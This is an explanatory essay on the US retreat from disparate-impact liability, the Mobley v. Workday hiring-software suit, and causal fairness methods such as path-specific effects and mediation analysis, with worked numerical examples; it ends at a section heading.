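The US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability since April 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal funds. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July,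 and will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

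In employment, the main change so far is an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued on June 9, 2026. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for a practice's effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. On the office's reading, disparate-impact law reaches only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, and background checks and aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that their alternative is equally effective.

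This reading would make disparate impact indirect evidence of disparate treatment. A finding of no direct effect would then help a defendant more than it does under *Griggs*, although an employer could still have picked a neutral criterion in order to exclude a group.

The EEOC has moved in the same direction. In July it voted to scrap the EEO-1, a report in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex, and opened the plan to public comment (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, an opinion piece against the change). In October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

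None of this repeals the 1991 statute. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch and does not bind courts, and the EEOC's guidelines never had the force of law. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits under Title VII. The Title VI changes have a greater practical effect because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations under that title, so nobody else can enforce them once an agency stops.

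### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent private suit over automated hiring, Mobley v. Workday, depends heavily on disparate impact. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In its 2024 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let his disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability proceed. It also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software.

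Lin found the allegations of causation sufficient because of the number and timing of the rejections, the alleged bias in the training data, and published research on similar algorithms. A plaintiff has to meet this low standard only at the start of a case. Being rejected 100 times does not show how similar applicants of another race or age fared. The EEOC supported Mobley at this stage and cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

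In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California then allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. It said the critical issue was whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on them. One of the tools at issue compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

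In June 2026, Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday responded that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). If that is true, it shows that no protected trait is an input, but it does not answer the claim about proxies, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications and still result from an illness.

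Outsiders may not see the evidence that would settle the matter. Earlier that month, Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's case summary of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age-discrimination statute.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings from November 10, 2026, in which Workday asked the judge to reject nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI features scored them, and that the employers made the decisions. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation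 and did not analyse age, because the data produced in the case do not include it. Without ages, nobody can calculate the disparity between age groups, let alone the direct effect of age.

Workday offers its own causal comparison, saying that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is the right kind of comparison for a disparate-impact claim because it varies the practice being challenged. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the useful figures would be the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced in each group of employers, adjusted for differences between the employers. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

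## Permitted and forbidden causal paths

A ban on every effect of race is too broad for many jobs, because it would stop an employer from considering experience whenever race affects who gets it. A ban on the direct effect alone is too narrow, since the employer could still reject everyone from a mostly Black neighbourhood, including the few white applicants who live there. An intermediate rule has to forbid the effects of race along some causal paths and permit them along others.

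Suppose a company's ratings of applicants follow the equations below. A is 0 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, P measures how deprived an applicant's neighbourhood is, and M is years of relevant experience. The background factors are independent and average zero.

P = 2A + U_P

M = 10 − A − P + U_M

Y = 50 + 4M − 3P − 5A

Race affects the rating along four paths. Because the equations are linear, multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its effect.

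| Path | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Race → rating | −5 |
| Race → neighbourhood → rating | 2 × (−3) = −6 |
| Race → neighbourhood → experience → rating | 2 × (−1) × 4 = −8 |
| Race → experience → rating | (−1) × 4 = −4 |

The total effect is −23 and the direct effect is −5. Someone who accepts the use of experience but objects to any effect of race that passes through neighbourhood would forbid the first three paths, which have a combined effect of −19.

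That figure is a path-specific effect. To define one, imagine that every variable responds to a1 along the chosen paths and to a0 along all the others, and compare the resulting outcome with the outcome under a0. For the three forbidden paths, this gives

PSE = E[Y(a1, P(a1), M(a0, P(a1)))] − E[Y(a0)]

The nested term M(a0, P(a1)) is the experience an applicant would have if she lived where she would live as a Black person, but race did not otherwise affect her experience. The natural direct effect is the special case in which the only chosen path is the arrow from A to Y.

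### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of paths because they consider it tedious to judge every path. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if some path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable, such as a name, that A influences and that should not affect the prediction. On what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every path is suspect unless it contains a resolving variable, whereas on the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it contains a proxy.

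The same model can pass under one viewpoint and fail under the other. Suppose a model predicts ratings from experience alone, as Ŷ = 4M. If experience is a resolving variable, the model passes, although race lowers its predictions by 12 points. If neighbourhood is a proxy, the model fails, because 8 of those points come from the effect of neighbourhood on experience. The disputed path contains both a proxy and a resolving variable, and the definitions do not specify which label takes precedence.

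A predictor Ŷ is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution under do(P = p) is the same for every value p. Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure for a linear predictor Ŷ = λ_P P + λ_M M has three steps.

1. Fix the proxy at p, so that M = 10 − A − p + U_M.
2. Substitute this into the predictor, which becomes (λ_P − λ_M)p + λ_M(10 − A + U_M).
3. Choose the coefficients so that p drops out, which requires λ_P = λ_M.

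The result is Ŷ = λ_M(M + P), which adds back the experience that any applicant, Black or white, lost because of a deprived neighbourhood. The calculation requires the causal effect of neighbourhood on experience, which is −1. Regressing experience on neighbourhood would give −1.25 if half of the applicants were Black and U_P had a variance of 1, because race affects both variables.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that we cannot in general detect unresolved discrimination from observed data, even when we know which variables are resolving. They construct two worlds in which the protected attribute, the outcome, two features and the best predictor have the same joint distribution. In the first world, the best predictor uses only a resolving feature. In the second, it uses the sum of the protected attribute and the other feature, which always equals the resolving feature. The predictions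 are identical, but only the second predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The construction violates faithfulness because it relies on an exact coincidence, but they argue that such coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a predictor to cancel an unwanted influence.

### Constraining the forbidden effect

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, work with paths directly. They fit the statistical model that best explains the data among those in which the forbidden effect is close to zero:

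maximize L(data; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(data) ≤ ε_u

L is the likelihood, α the model's parameters, g an estimate of the forbidden path-specific effect, and the two ε terms the limits on how much of that effect is tolerated. The result is called a "fair world", the world closest to the real one among those where the effect stays within the limits.

They applied the method to the COMPAS data on reoffending. They treated prior convictions as the only mediator and forbade only the direct effect of race. In an unconstrained model, being Black instead of white directly multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Deleting race from the inputs instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

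They estimated a ratio of 2.1 for the COMPAS score itself and called the tool severely discriminatory. But the tool does not take race as an input, so this "direct" effect must come through inputs missing from their graph, such as family history and social status. The estimate cannot establish whether those paths are forbidden.

As with methods that equalize predictions between groups, the forbidden effects can offset one another. In the rating example, a model could keep the neighbourhood penalties of 6 and 8 points and add a 14-point bonus for being Black. The combined forbidden effect would then be zero, but white applicants from deprived neighbourhoods would receive the penalties without the bonus.

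The model is also hard to apply to new applicants, because they come from the real world and their records already contain the forbidden effects. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) notes that there is no obvious principled way to work out what a new applicant's record would have been in the fair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the variables whose models they constrain. With their simplest estimator, the prediction depends only on the protected attribute and the confounders. The rating example has no confounders, so all Black applicants would get one prediction and all white applicants another. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable, because using all of it as effectively as possible produces the discrimination.

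### Correcting one applicant's record

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, try to keep more of that information. They call a decision fair if it matches the one the person would have received if her attribute had been different only along the unfair paths. Their method uses the three steps for computing a counterfactual but changes A only on the arrows where the unfairness begins.

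Take a Black applicant with P = 3 and M = 8, whose rating is 50 + 32 − 9 − 5 = 68.

1. Infer her background factors. From the equations, U_P = 3 − 2 = 1 and U_M = 8 − (10 − 1 − 3) = 2.
2. Remove the effect of race on neighbourhood, which leaves P = 1.
3. Recompute her experience with the corrected neighbourhood, keeping the permitted effect of race. This gives M = 10 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 10.
4. Recompute the rating without the direct effect of race: 50 + 40 − 3 = 87.

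The correction of 19 points equals the forbidden effect. Removing only the direct effect would have given her 73, and removing all effects of race would have given her 91. Unlike averaging, the method gives her credit for the two years of experience that the rest of the model does not explain.

The correction also depends on the equations being right. If the fitted equation for a mediator has the wrong form, some of the influence of race ends up in the estimated background factor, and the correction doesn't remove it. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalize the model during training if the inferred background factors are distributed differently in the two groups.

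They tested this on census data, predicting who earns over $50,000 while removing the direct effect of sex and its effects through marital status. The unrestricted model was about 83% accurate. Nabi and Shpitser's constraint reduced accuracy to 72%, while the correction method reached about 80% at an intermediate stage of training. After further training with the penalty, the correction method's accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a classifier that ignores its inputs. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and no test score shows which stage is fairest.

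### Department choice and who labels the paths

Berkeley's admissions show how much depends on the labels. In the equations given earlier, women are 20 points less likely than men to apply to science departments, where the admission rate is 70 points higher than in the arts. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) works through a similar admissions case, first treating the path through department choice as fair and then as unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the corresponding corrections for a linear model. To change an applicant's sex from a to ā along the unfair paths, add to her outcome

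θ_AY(ā − a) if only the direct path is unfair, or

(θ_AY + θ_AD θ_DY)(ā − a) if the path through department choice is unfair too.

Each θ is the coefficient on an arrow, and D is the department. With women coded as 1 and men as 0, θ_AY is 0, θ_AD is −0.2 and θ_DY is 0.7. With the same records, the correction for women is therefore zero under the first label, which means the university did not discriminate, and 14 percentage points under the second, which means it was responsible for the whole gap.

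The path through department choice could reasonably be labeled either permitted or forbidden. If women simply preferred other subjects, the university can say it judged them by the same standard as men. If schools steered girls away from science, or the university created fewer places in the subjects women prefer, department choice looks more like a channel for discrimination. Admissions records don't show which of these accounts is correct.

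Nabi and Shpitser use human intuition as the standard for which paths are fair, and they expect the answer to vary by job. In their example, a path from sex to hiring through a strength test is fair in construction but not in accounting. Silva also considers value judgements necessary to the method. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as allowing institutions to decide which paths are admissible. This is a poor arrangement when the institution is itself being audited, because a university could clear itself by labelling the path through department choice as fair. In a lawsuit, the court would decide, for instance by ruling on business necessity.

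An auditor can report the effects along different paths separately instead of choosing which paths to permit. In their résumé audit, Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies, and estimate the effect through each set. Because qualifications and address may influence each other, the effects depend on which set the auditor changes first, so Yu and colleagues average over the two orders. They add that the legal and social context determines what each effect means. Readers who disagree with their classification can at least see how much the results depend on it.

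Other recent work tries to learn the paths from data. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) uses a language model to help construct the graph, then counts the direct and indirect paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. A count gives a negligible path the same weight as a strong one. *Causal Humility* (2026) warns that choosing a different graph can turn a direct path into a mediated one and so change the verdict on fairness. Even a correct graph would show only which paths exist, and someone would still have to decide which are fair. Some critics think that drawing the paths is already a moral judgement.

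### When one variable needs two values

In the rating example, the disputed path runs from race through neighbourhood to experience. If the company may use experience however it arose but may not penalize the address itself, measuring the forbidden effect requires neighbourhood to take its a1 value where it affects the rating directly and its a0 value where it affects experience. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness because it must take different values on the two paths. They prove that no set of experiments can identify the effect, even without hidden confounding.

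The proof uses the graph A → P → M → Y, with a further arrow from P to Y. We can read it as a hiring case in which A is race and Y is the hiring decision. P is 1 for people who live in a favoured district. Two thirds of white applicants and one third of Black applicants live there. Everyone in that district has experience (M = 1) and nobody else does. The employer hires anyone with a favoured address or experience, and hires half of the rest at random. It therefore hires 5/6 of white applicants and 2/3 of Black applicants.

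Two different populations fit this description:

| Would live in the favoured district | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever their race | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only if white | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only if Black | 1/3 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose each person had the address they would have if Black and the experience they would have if white. In the first population, everyone would have a favorable address or favorable experience, so the employer would hire them all. In the second, a third of people would have neither, and half of those would be hired, so the hiring rate would be 5/6. The white hiring rate is also 5/6, so the forbidden effect is +17 percentage points in the first population and zero in the second. Yet any experiment that sets race, address or experience gives the same results in both populations. The forbidden effect depends on how each person's address if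 white is related to their address if Black, and nobody can observe both.

A variable other than A is a recanting witness if it lies on a chosen path from A to Y and an excluded path also runs from it to Y. If there is a recanting witness, the effect is not identified. If there is none, and no hidden confounding, experiments identify the effect. A safe approach is therefore to label only the arrows that leave A. Forbidding the arrow from race to neighbourhood, along with everything that follows from it, gives the −19 calculated earlier without any conflict.

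Stronger assumptions can also help identify the forbidden effect. If the equations are linear, it is the sum of the effects along two paths, −5 − 6 = −11. In the hiring case, the assumption that nobody would live in the favoured district only if they were Black rules out the first population. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lets a language model's output depend on the protected attribute along business-necessity paths. Identification is assured if the permitted set also contains the mediators that influence its members. Otherwise, the method makes a similar assumption, that people keep their relative rank on each variable when its causes change. This is often plausible, but no experiment can confirm it.

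If the forbidden effect still cannot be identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest constraining a larger, identifiable effect that includes it. This works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign. Otherwise, they could cancel, making the larger effect small even when the forbidden one is not. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes identifiable, calling it "redefining success".

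### The cost of enforcing causal fairness

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel raise a different objection, which applies even if we know all the equations. They argue that causal fairness constraints usually lead to decisions that everyone involved would consider worse, including people who want to help the disadvantaged group.

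In one simulation, 100,000 applicants apply to a college with places for half of them. A third belong to a target group that has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunity affects both applicants' preparation and their test scores, and the college sees only race and test scores. Under the simulation's equations, the target group averages 51 on the test and the other applicants average 60. The college permits effects of race that pass through preparation but forbids the path race → opportunity → score → decision, which might reflect access to test coaching.

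The best policy that satisfies this constraint is a lottery in which every applicant has a 50% chance of admission. It admits about 16,700 people from the target group, and the equations imply that about 62% of those admitted would graduate. If the college instead took the half of each group most likely to graduate, the target group would get the same number of places and more students would graduate. The college could then move a few places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery, while admitting more of the target group.

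Fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. Only a lottery meets this requirement. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average must equal the maximum, so everyone included in it must also have the maximum chance. Since a change of race could turn any score into any other, the average includes everyone in the other group, and the same argument then covers the first group. If the application also included age, and race did not affect age, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

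The paper's broader theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two related criteria. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy within the same budget is better according to every decision-maker in a certain class. In the example, the class consists of people who value graduation and either value diversity or are indifferent to it. An efficient policy has a cutoff for each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cutoff determines the other, so that one choice would have to satisfy several fairness constraints at once, which happens only by coincidence.

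The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within a group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all, and that the value of applicants varies continuously. It also requires the path-specific criterion to hold separately in at least two categories of applicants, so as stated it does not cover a single constraint on a population average, such as Nabi and Shpitser's. The lottery result is narrower still, because it requires fairness at every combination of race and score. If race shifted everyone's score by the same amount, cutoffs that differed by that amount would satisfy the criterion. The paper describes such uniform effects as exceptional.

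Opportunity is also a recanting witness in this graph, because it affects the score along both a forbidden path and a permitted one. The simulation's designers can check the criterion only because they wrote the equations, whereas a real college could not check it from data.

*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) reuses the admissions model and accepts the result, but proposes another measure of fairness that many efficient policies satisfy. A defender of the causal criteria could instead challenge the comparison. The efficient policies generally use different cutoffs for different races, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions. Rules against discrimination also exist partly to limit how institutions pursue their goals, so showing that the rules make those goals harder to achieve does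 not refute the rules. These replies are weaker against the lottery, which ignores preparation even though the college had labelled its influence as fair. The theorems matter less to an auditor, because measuring an effect along a path does not commit anyone to a policy that makes it zero.

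## The assumptions that identify a direct effect from observational data

The natural direct effect of −12 points in the hiring example depends on a hiring rate that nobody observed. This is the 42% rate for people whom the employer judges as women but who have the experience they would have had as men. The earlier calculation got this figure by combining men's experience with women's hiring rates, which is valid only under certain assumptions. Data and assumptions identify a causal quantity when together they leave only one possible value for it. Most of the assumptions that identify a natural direct effect are familiar from other observational studies. Cross-world independence is the unusual one, because it concerns how the experience a person would have as a man relates to the decision the same person would get as a woman.

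### Deriving the mediation formula

Take applicants who share the same confounders, Z = z. Following the proof that Pearl gave in 2001, we can turn the unobserved hiring rate into observed ones in four steps:

E[Y(a1, M(a0)) | z]

= Σ_m E[Y(a1, m) | M(a0) = m, z] · P(M(a0) = m | z)

= Σ_m E[Y(a1, m) | z] · P(M(a0) = m | z)

= Σ_m E[Y(a1, m) | a1, m, z] · P(M(a0) = m | a0, z)

= Σ_m E[Y | a1, m, z] · P(m | a0, z)

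1. Sort people by the experience they would have had as men. This requires well-defined counterfactuals: for someone who would have had experience m as a man, keeping that experience must be equivalent to having somebody set it to m. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) lists this requirement separately because it links two hypothetical outcomes, whereas the usual consistency assumption links a hypothetical outcome to a recorded one.
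2. Drop the condition M(a0) = m from the hiring rate. Cross-world independence allows this. Among people with the same confounders, those who would have had experience m as men must be neither more nor less likely than the rest to get the job as women with experience m.
3. Replace "everyone" with the people actually in each group. This requires that there be no unmeasured confounding between sex and experience, sex and hiring, or experience and hiring. It also requires overlap, meaning that the records include women with every level of experience that men have.
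4. Replace hypothetical decisions and experience with recorded ones. This again relies on well-defined counterfactuals, because the recorded decision about a woman with experience m has to be her Y(a1, m).

Averaging over the confounders and subtracting the men's own hiring rate gives the mediation formula:

NDE(a0→a1) = Σ_z Σ_m [E(Y | a1, m, z) − E(Y | a0, m, z)] · P(m | a0, z) · P(z)

In the hiring example, this gives the −12 points calculated earlier. Fairness researchers adopted both the formula and its assumptions. Nabi and Shpitser, for instance, assume cross-world independence to estimate direct effects.

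### Checking the ordinary premises

The hiring records list experience only as yes or no, which may be too coarse for the counterfactuals to be well defined. Suppose the employer ignores sex and hires 75% of applicants with long experience, 45% of those with short experience and 30% of those with none. If five sixths of the experienced men have long experience but only one sixth of the experienced women do, the employer will hire 70% of experienced men and 50% of experienced women, as in the original table. The formula still gives −12, although sex has no direct effect. The decision about a woman "with experience" depends on how much she has, so Y(a1, 1) is not well defined. Recording the length of each applicant's experience would solve this problem.

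Overlap holds in the example because 40% of the women have experience. If none of them did, the records would not show how the employer treats experienced women. Its hiring rate for them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the direct effect could be anything from −42 to +18 points. A regression without an interaction term would still produce a single estimate by assuming that the employer rewards experience equally in both sexes.

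The version of the example that includes age illustrates confounding. With equal numbers of men and women, the natural direct effect was −7.2 points. An auditor without data on age would compare rates of 56% for experienced women and 76% for experienced men, and 32% for inexperienced women and 36% for inexperienced men. The formula would give −13.6 points, almost double the correct figure.

Confounding between experience and hiring is harder to rule out, and assigning sex at random would not remove it. If only unusually able women get experience, experienced women will be more able than experienced men on average. An employer who hires equal proportions of experienced women and experienced men is then discriminating against women, but the formula will not detect it.

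In his 2014 paper, Pearl shows that an analyst can adjust for one set of variables to remove confounding between sex and experience, and a different set to remove confounding of their effects on hiring. He also shows that adjusting for all the variables at once can introduce bias in some graphs. The variables that remove confounding between experience and hiring must not be effects of sex. If education is one of them and sex affects it, education is a recanting witness, like neighbourhood in the rating example, and the natural direct effect is not identified without further assumptions, even if education is measured.

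### What experiments on sex and experience leave open

If a researcher could assign both sex and experience at random, every no-confounding assumption would hold. The researcher would learn that the employer hires 50% of people as women with experience and 30% as women without it. From a second experiment that assigned only sex, the researcher would learn that 60% of people get experience as men. Neither experiment would reveal whether the people who get experience as men are the same people the employer would hire as experienced women. The researcher can't observe both outcomes for the same person, because the first requires making that person a man and the second requires making them a woman.

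The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats cross-world independence as a stronger assumption than the others, since no physical experiment can ensure it. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) recall Robins and Greenland's view that testing it would require a trial in which each person goes through both conditions, with no carryover between them. Nobody can live through two careers this way. A researcher can send an employer a man's real application under a woman's name, but that changes only what the employer perceives.

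Without cross-world independence, we can still work out the range of possible values. The unobserved hiring rate is the sum of two overlaps:

P(Y(a1, 1) = 1 and M(a0) = 1) + P(Y(a1, 0) = 1 and M(a0) = 0)

If two groups make up shares p and q of a population, their overlap is at most the smaller share and at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative.

- As women with experience, 50% would get the job, and 60% would have experience as men. The overlap is between 10% and 50%.
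- As women without experience, 30% would get the job, and 40% would lack experience as men. The overlap is between 0 and 30%.

The hiring rate is therefore between 10% and 80%. Subtracting the men's rate of 54% gives a natural direct effect between −44 and +26 points. Under cross-world independence, each overlap is a product, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. These add up to a hiring rate of 42%, so the natural direct effect is the familiar −12 points.

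Robins and Richardson derived these bounds for yes-or-no variables. Nabi and Benkeser warn in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) that such bounds can be wider than necessary. In this example, however, both extremes are possible, and the table describes a population for each.

| Experience as a man | Would get the job as a woman | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
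|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only with experience | 50% | 10% |
| Yes | Only without experience | 0 | 30% |
| Yes | Never | 10% | 20% |
| No | Only with experience | 0 | 40% |
| No | Only without experience | 30% | 0 |
| No | Never | 10% | 0 |

In both populations, 60% of people would have experience if they were men, and the employer would hire 50% of people if they were women with experience and 30% if they were women without it. If chance alone determines who would have experience as a woman and how the employer would respond to each person as a man, both populations also match the rest of the hiring records. Using women as the baseline does not help, since the effect of judging women as men, previously +8 points, could be anything from −28 to +32 points.

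Both populations are strange, because 30% of people in each would get the job as women only if they had no experience. Suppose instead that having experience never prevents a woman from getting the job. Then 30% of people would get the job as women regardless of experience, 20% only with experience and 50% never. The unobserved hiring rate must be between 30% and 50%, so the direct effect is between −24 and −4 points. If we also suppose that nobody would have experience only as a woman, the range narrows to −16 to −4. These assumptions are about individuals and no experiment can fully check them either, but they are easier to defend from knowledge of the labour market. They are enough to conclude that the employer's treatment of women reduces their chance of being hired.

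Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting the bounds whenever possible, even when they are wide, because the bounds separate what the data establish from what depends on assuming cross-world independence. This is good advice for auditors, who usually report only a single figure.

### How cross-world independence can fail

Cross-world independence can fail even when nothing confounds experience and hiring within either sex. Suppose half of all applicants write forceful application letters, and their sex does not affect whether they do. Forcefulness helps men gain experience early in their careers, but does not help women. Of the forceful applicants, 80% would have experience if they were men and 40% if they were women; of the others, 40% would have it in either case. The employer considers a letter's tone only when the applicant is an experienced woman, hiring 30% of those who write forcefully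 and 70% of the rest.

These figures reproduce the original hiring table. Among women, forcefulness affects hiring but not experience, and among men it affects experience but not hiring, so it does not confound the two within either sex. But forceful people are the most likely to have experience if they are men, and the employer penalises them if they are experienced women. If everyone had the experience they would have as men but the employer judged them as women, it would hire 30% of the forceful people and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46% of the others, or 38% overall. The natural direct effect is therefore −16 points rather than −12.

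If an auditor recorded the tone of the letters and treated it as a confounder, the formula would give −16. The error would also disappear if the employer penalised forcefulness equally in all women, for example by hiring 10% of inexperienced women with forceful letters and 50% of the others. Cross-world independence would still be false, but the errors for people with and without experience would cancel. The assumption is therefore sufficient for the formula to be correct, but not necessary.

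Andrews and Didelez construct a medical example with the same structure. A hypothetical gene slows people's walking unless they have had a knee replacement, and worsens scarring if they have had one. The researcher wants to know how much of the operation's effect on quality of life comes from faster walking. The gene affects both walking speed without surgery and quality of life with surgery, so these two variables are dependent even though they belong to different counterfactual worlds. In simulations with medically plausible values and a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula was wrong by up to 4 percentage points. In one case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. It missed more than two thirds of the effect, but was still far more informative than the bounds, which ran from −42.4 to +56.6.

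*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives another example, about ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Participants in a trial receive the drug at random and can visit a clinic that treats a side effect harmful to their sight. People outside the trial have no clinic and decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. Those who readily accept medical care are more likely to take the drug outside the trial and more likely to use the clinic inside it. The data identify the controlled effect of having the clinic, both with and without the drug, but not the natural direct effect, which depends on how the clinic would help the people who choose to take the drug.

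### The dispute between Pearl and Robins

Pearl derives cross-world independence from an assumption about the structural equations. In the hiring example, these have the form

M = f_M(A, U_M)

Y = f_Y(A, M, U_Y)

Once sex is set to a0, a person's experience M(a0) depends only on the background factor U_M. Once sex is set to a1 and experience to m, the decision Y(a1, m) depends only on the background factor U_Y. If U_M and U_Y are independent, so are M(a0) and Y(a1, m). If there are confounders Z, it is enough for U_M and U_Y to be independent among people with the same Z.

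With this argument, researchers can ask whether anything unrecorded affects both experience and hiring, instead of having to judge directly whether one counterfactual is independent of another, which few people can do. Pearl accepts that the assumption is untestable and that no experimental design can make it true, so it has to hold naturally in the population. He defends it as conceptually meaningful and not very different from the assumptions about confounding that researchers routinely make. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) similarly finds that a causal graph makes particular cross-world assumptions relatively easy to examine, provided one reads the graph as a set of equations with independent errors.

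James Robins, an epidemiologist and biostatistician, interprets the same graph as assuming that Y(a, m) is independent of M(a) when a is the same in both, with no assumption about how Y(a1, m) and M(a0) are related. Any population that meets Pearl's assumptions also meets Robins's, but not the reverse. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes Robins's model as "single world" because an experiment could in principle verify all of its restrictions. Under this model, the hiring example has no single answer, only bounds of −44 to +26 points. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) calls this approach "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative", since it lets researchers ask about the nested counterfactual but not answer using assumptions that no experiment could check.

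The statistician Philip Dawid objected to counterfactuals more generally in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). He argued that predicting the effects of an action requires only the distribution of outcomes under each option, and that conclusions about how one person's outcomes under different options are related can depend on assumptions with no empirical support. A rejected applicant who alleges discrimination is asking about the cause of something that has already happened. Dawid accepted that such questions involve counterfactuals, but warned that the answers may remain ambiguous however much data there is.

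Pearl is right that a careful researcher would look for common causes in either case. Anyone who asked whether something unrecorded affects both experience and hiring might think of forcefulness, and Robins and colleagues' example also has a common cause that a full graph would include. But as Robins argues, the two kinds of assumption differ in whether an experiment can show that they are wrong. Assigning experience at random could reveal ordinary confounding between experience and hiring. In the forcefulness example, the results of such an experiment would match the records exactly, so it could not reveal the error. An audit that relies on cross-world independence should therefore defend that assumption separately, rather than treat a successful test for confounding as evidence for it.

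### Individual counterfactuals need more

If the errors are independent, the data identify the average direct effect, but not what would have happened to a particular person. We cannot tell from records, or from an experiment that assigns sex, whether the woman who scored 74 on the hiring test would have scored 80 as a man, as the plausible test-score equation implies, or 60, as the rival equation implies. If the scores that people would get as men and as women have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, her expected score as a man is 70 + 10ρ, which ranges from 60 when ρ = −1 to 80 when ρ = 1.

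Kusner and colleagues admit this limitation in the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness. They say structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations produce the same distributions. Once a model has passed the available tests, they treat its remaining assumptions as conjecture, to be revised if, for example, someone measures a previously hidden variable.

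Another option is to require approximate fairness under several rival models at once, but researchers must still judge which models to include. A predictor that was exactly fair under both test-score equations would have to treat someone 10 points above their group's average the same as someone 10 points below it, so the score would be nearly useless.

### Splitting the attribute into components

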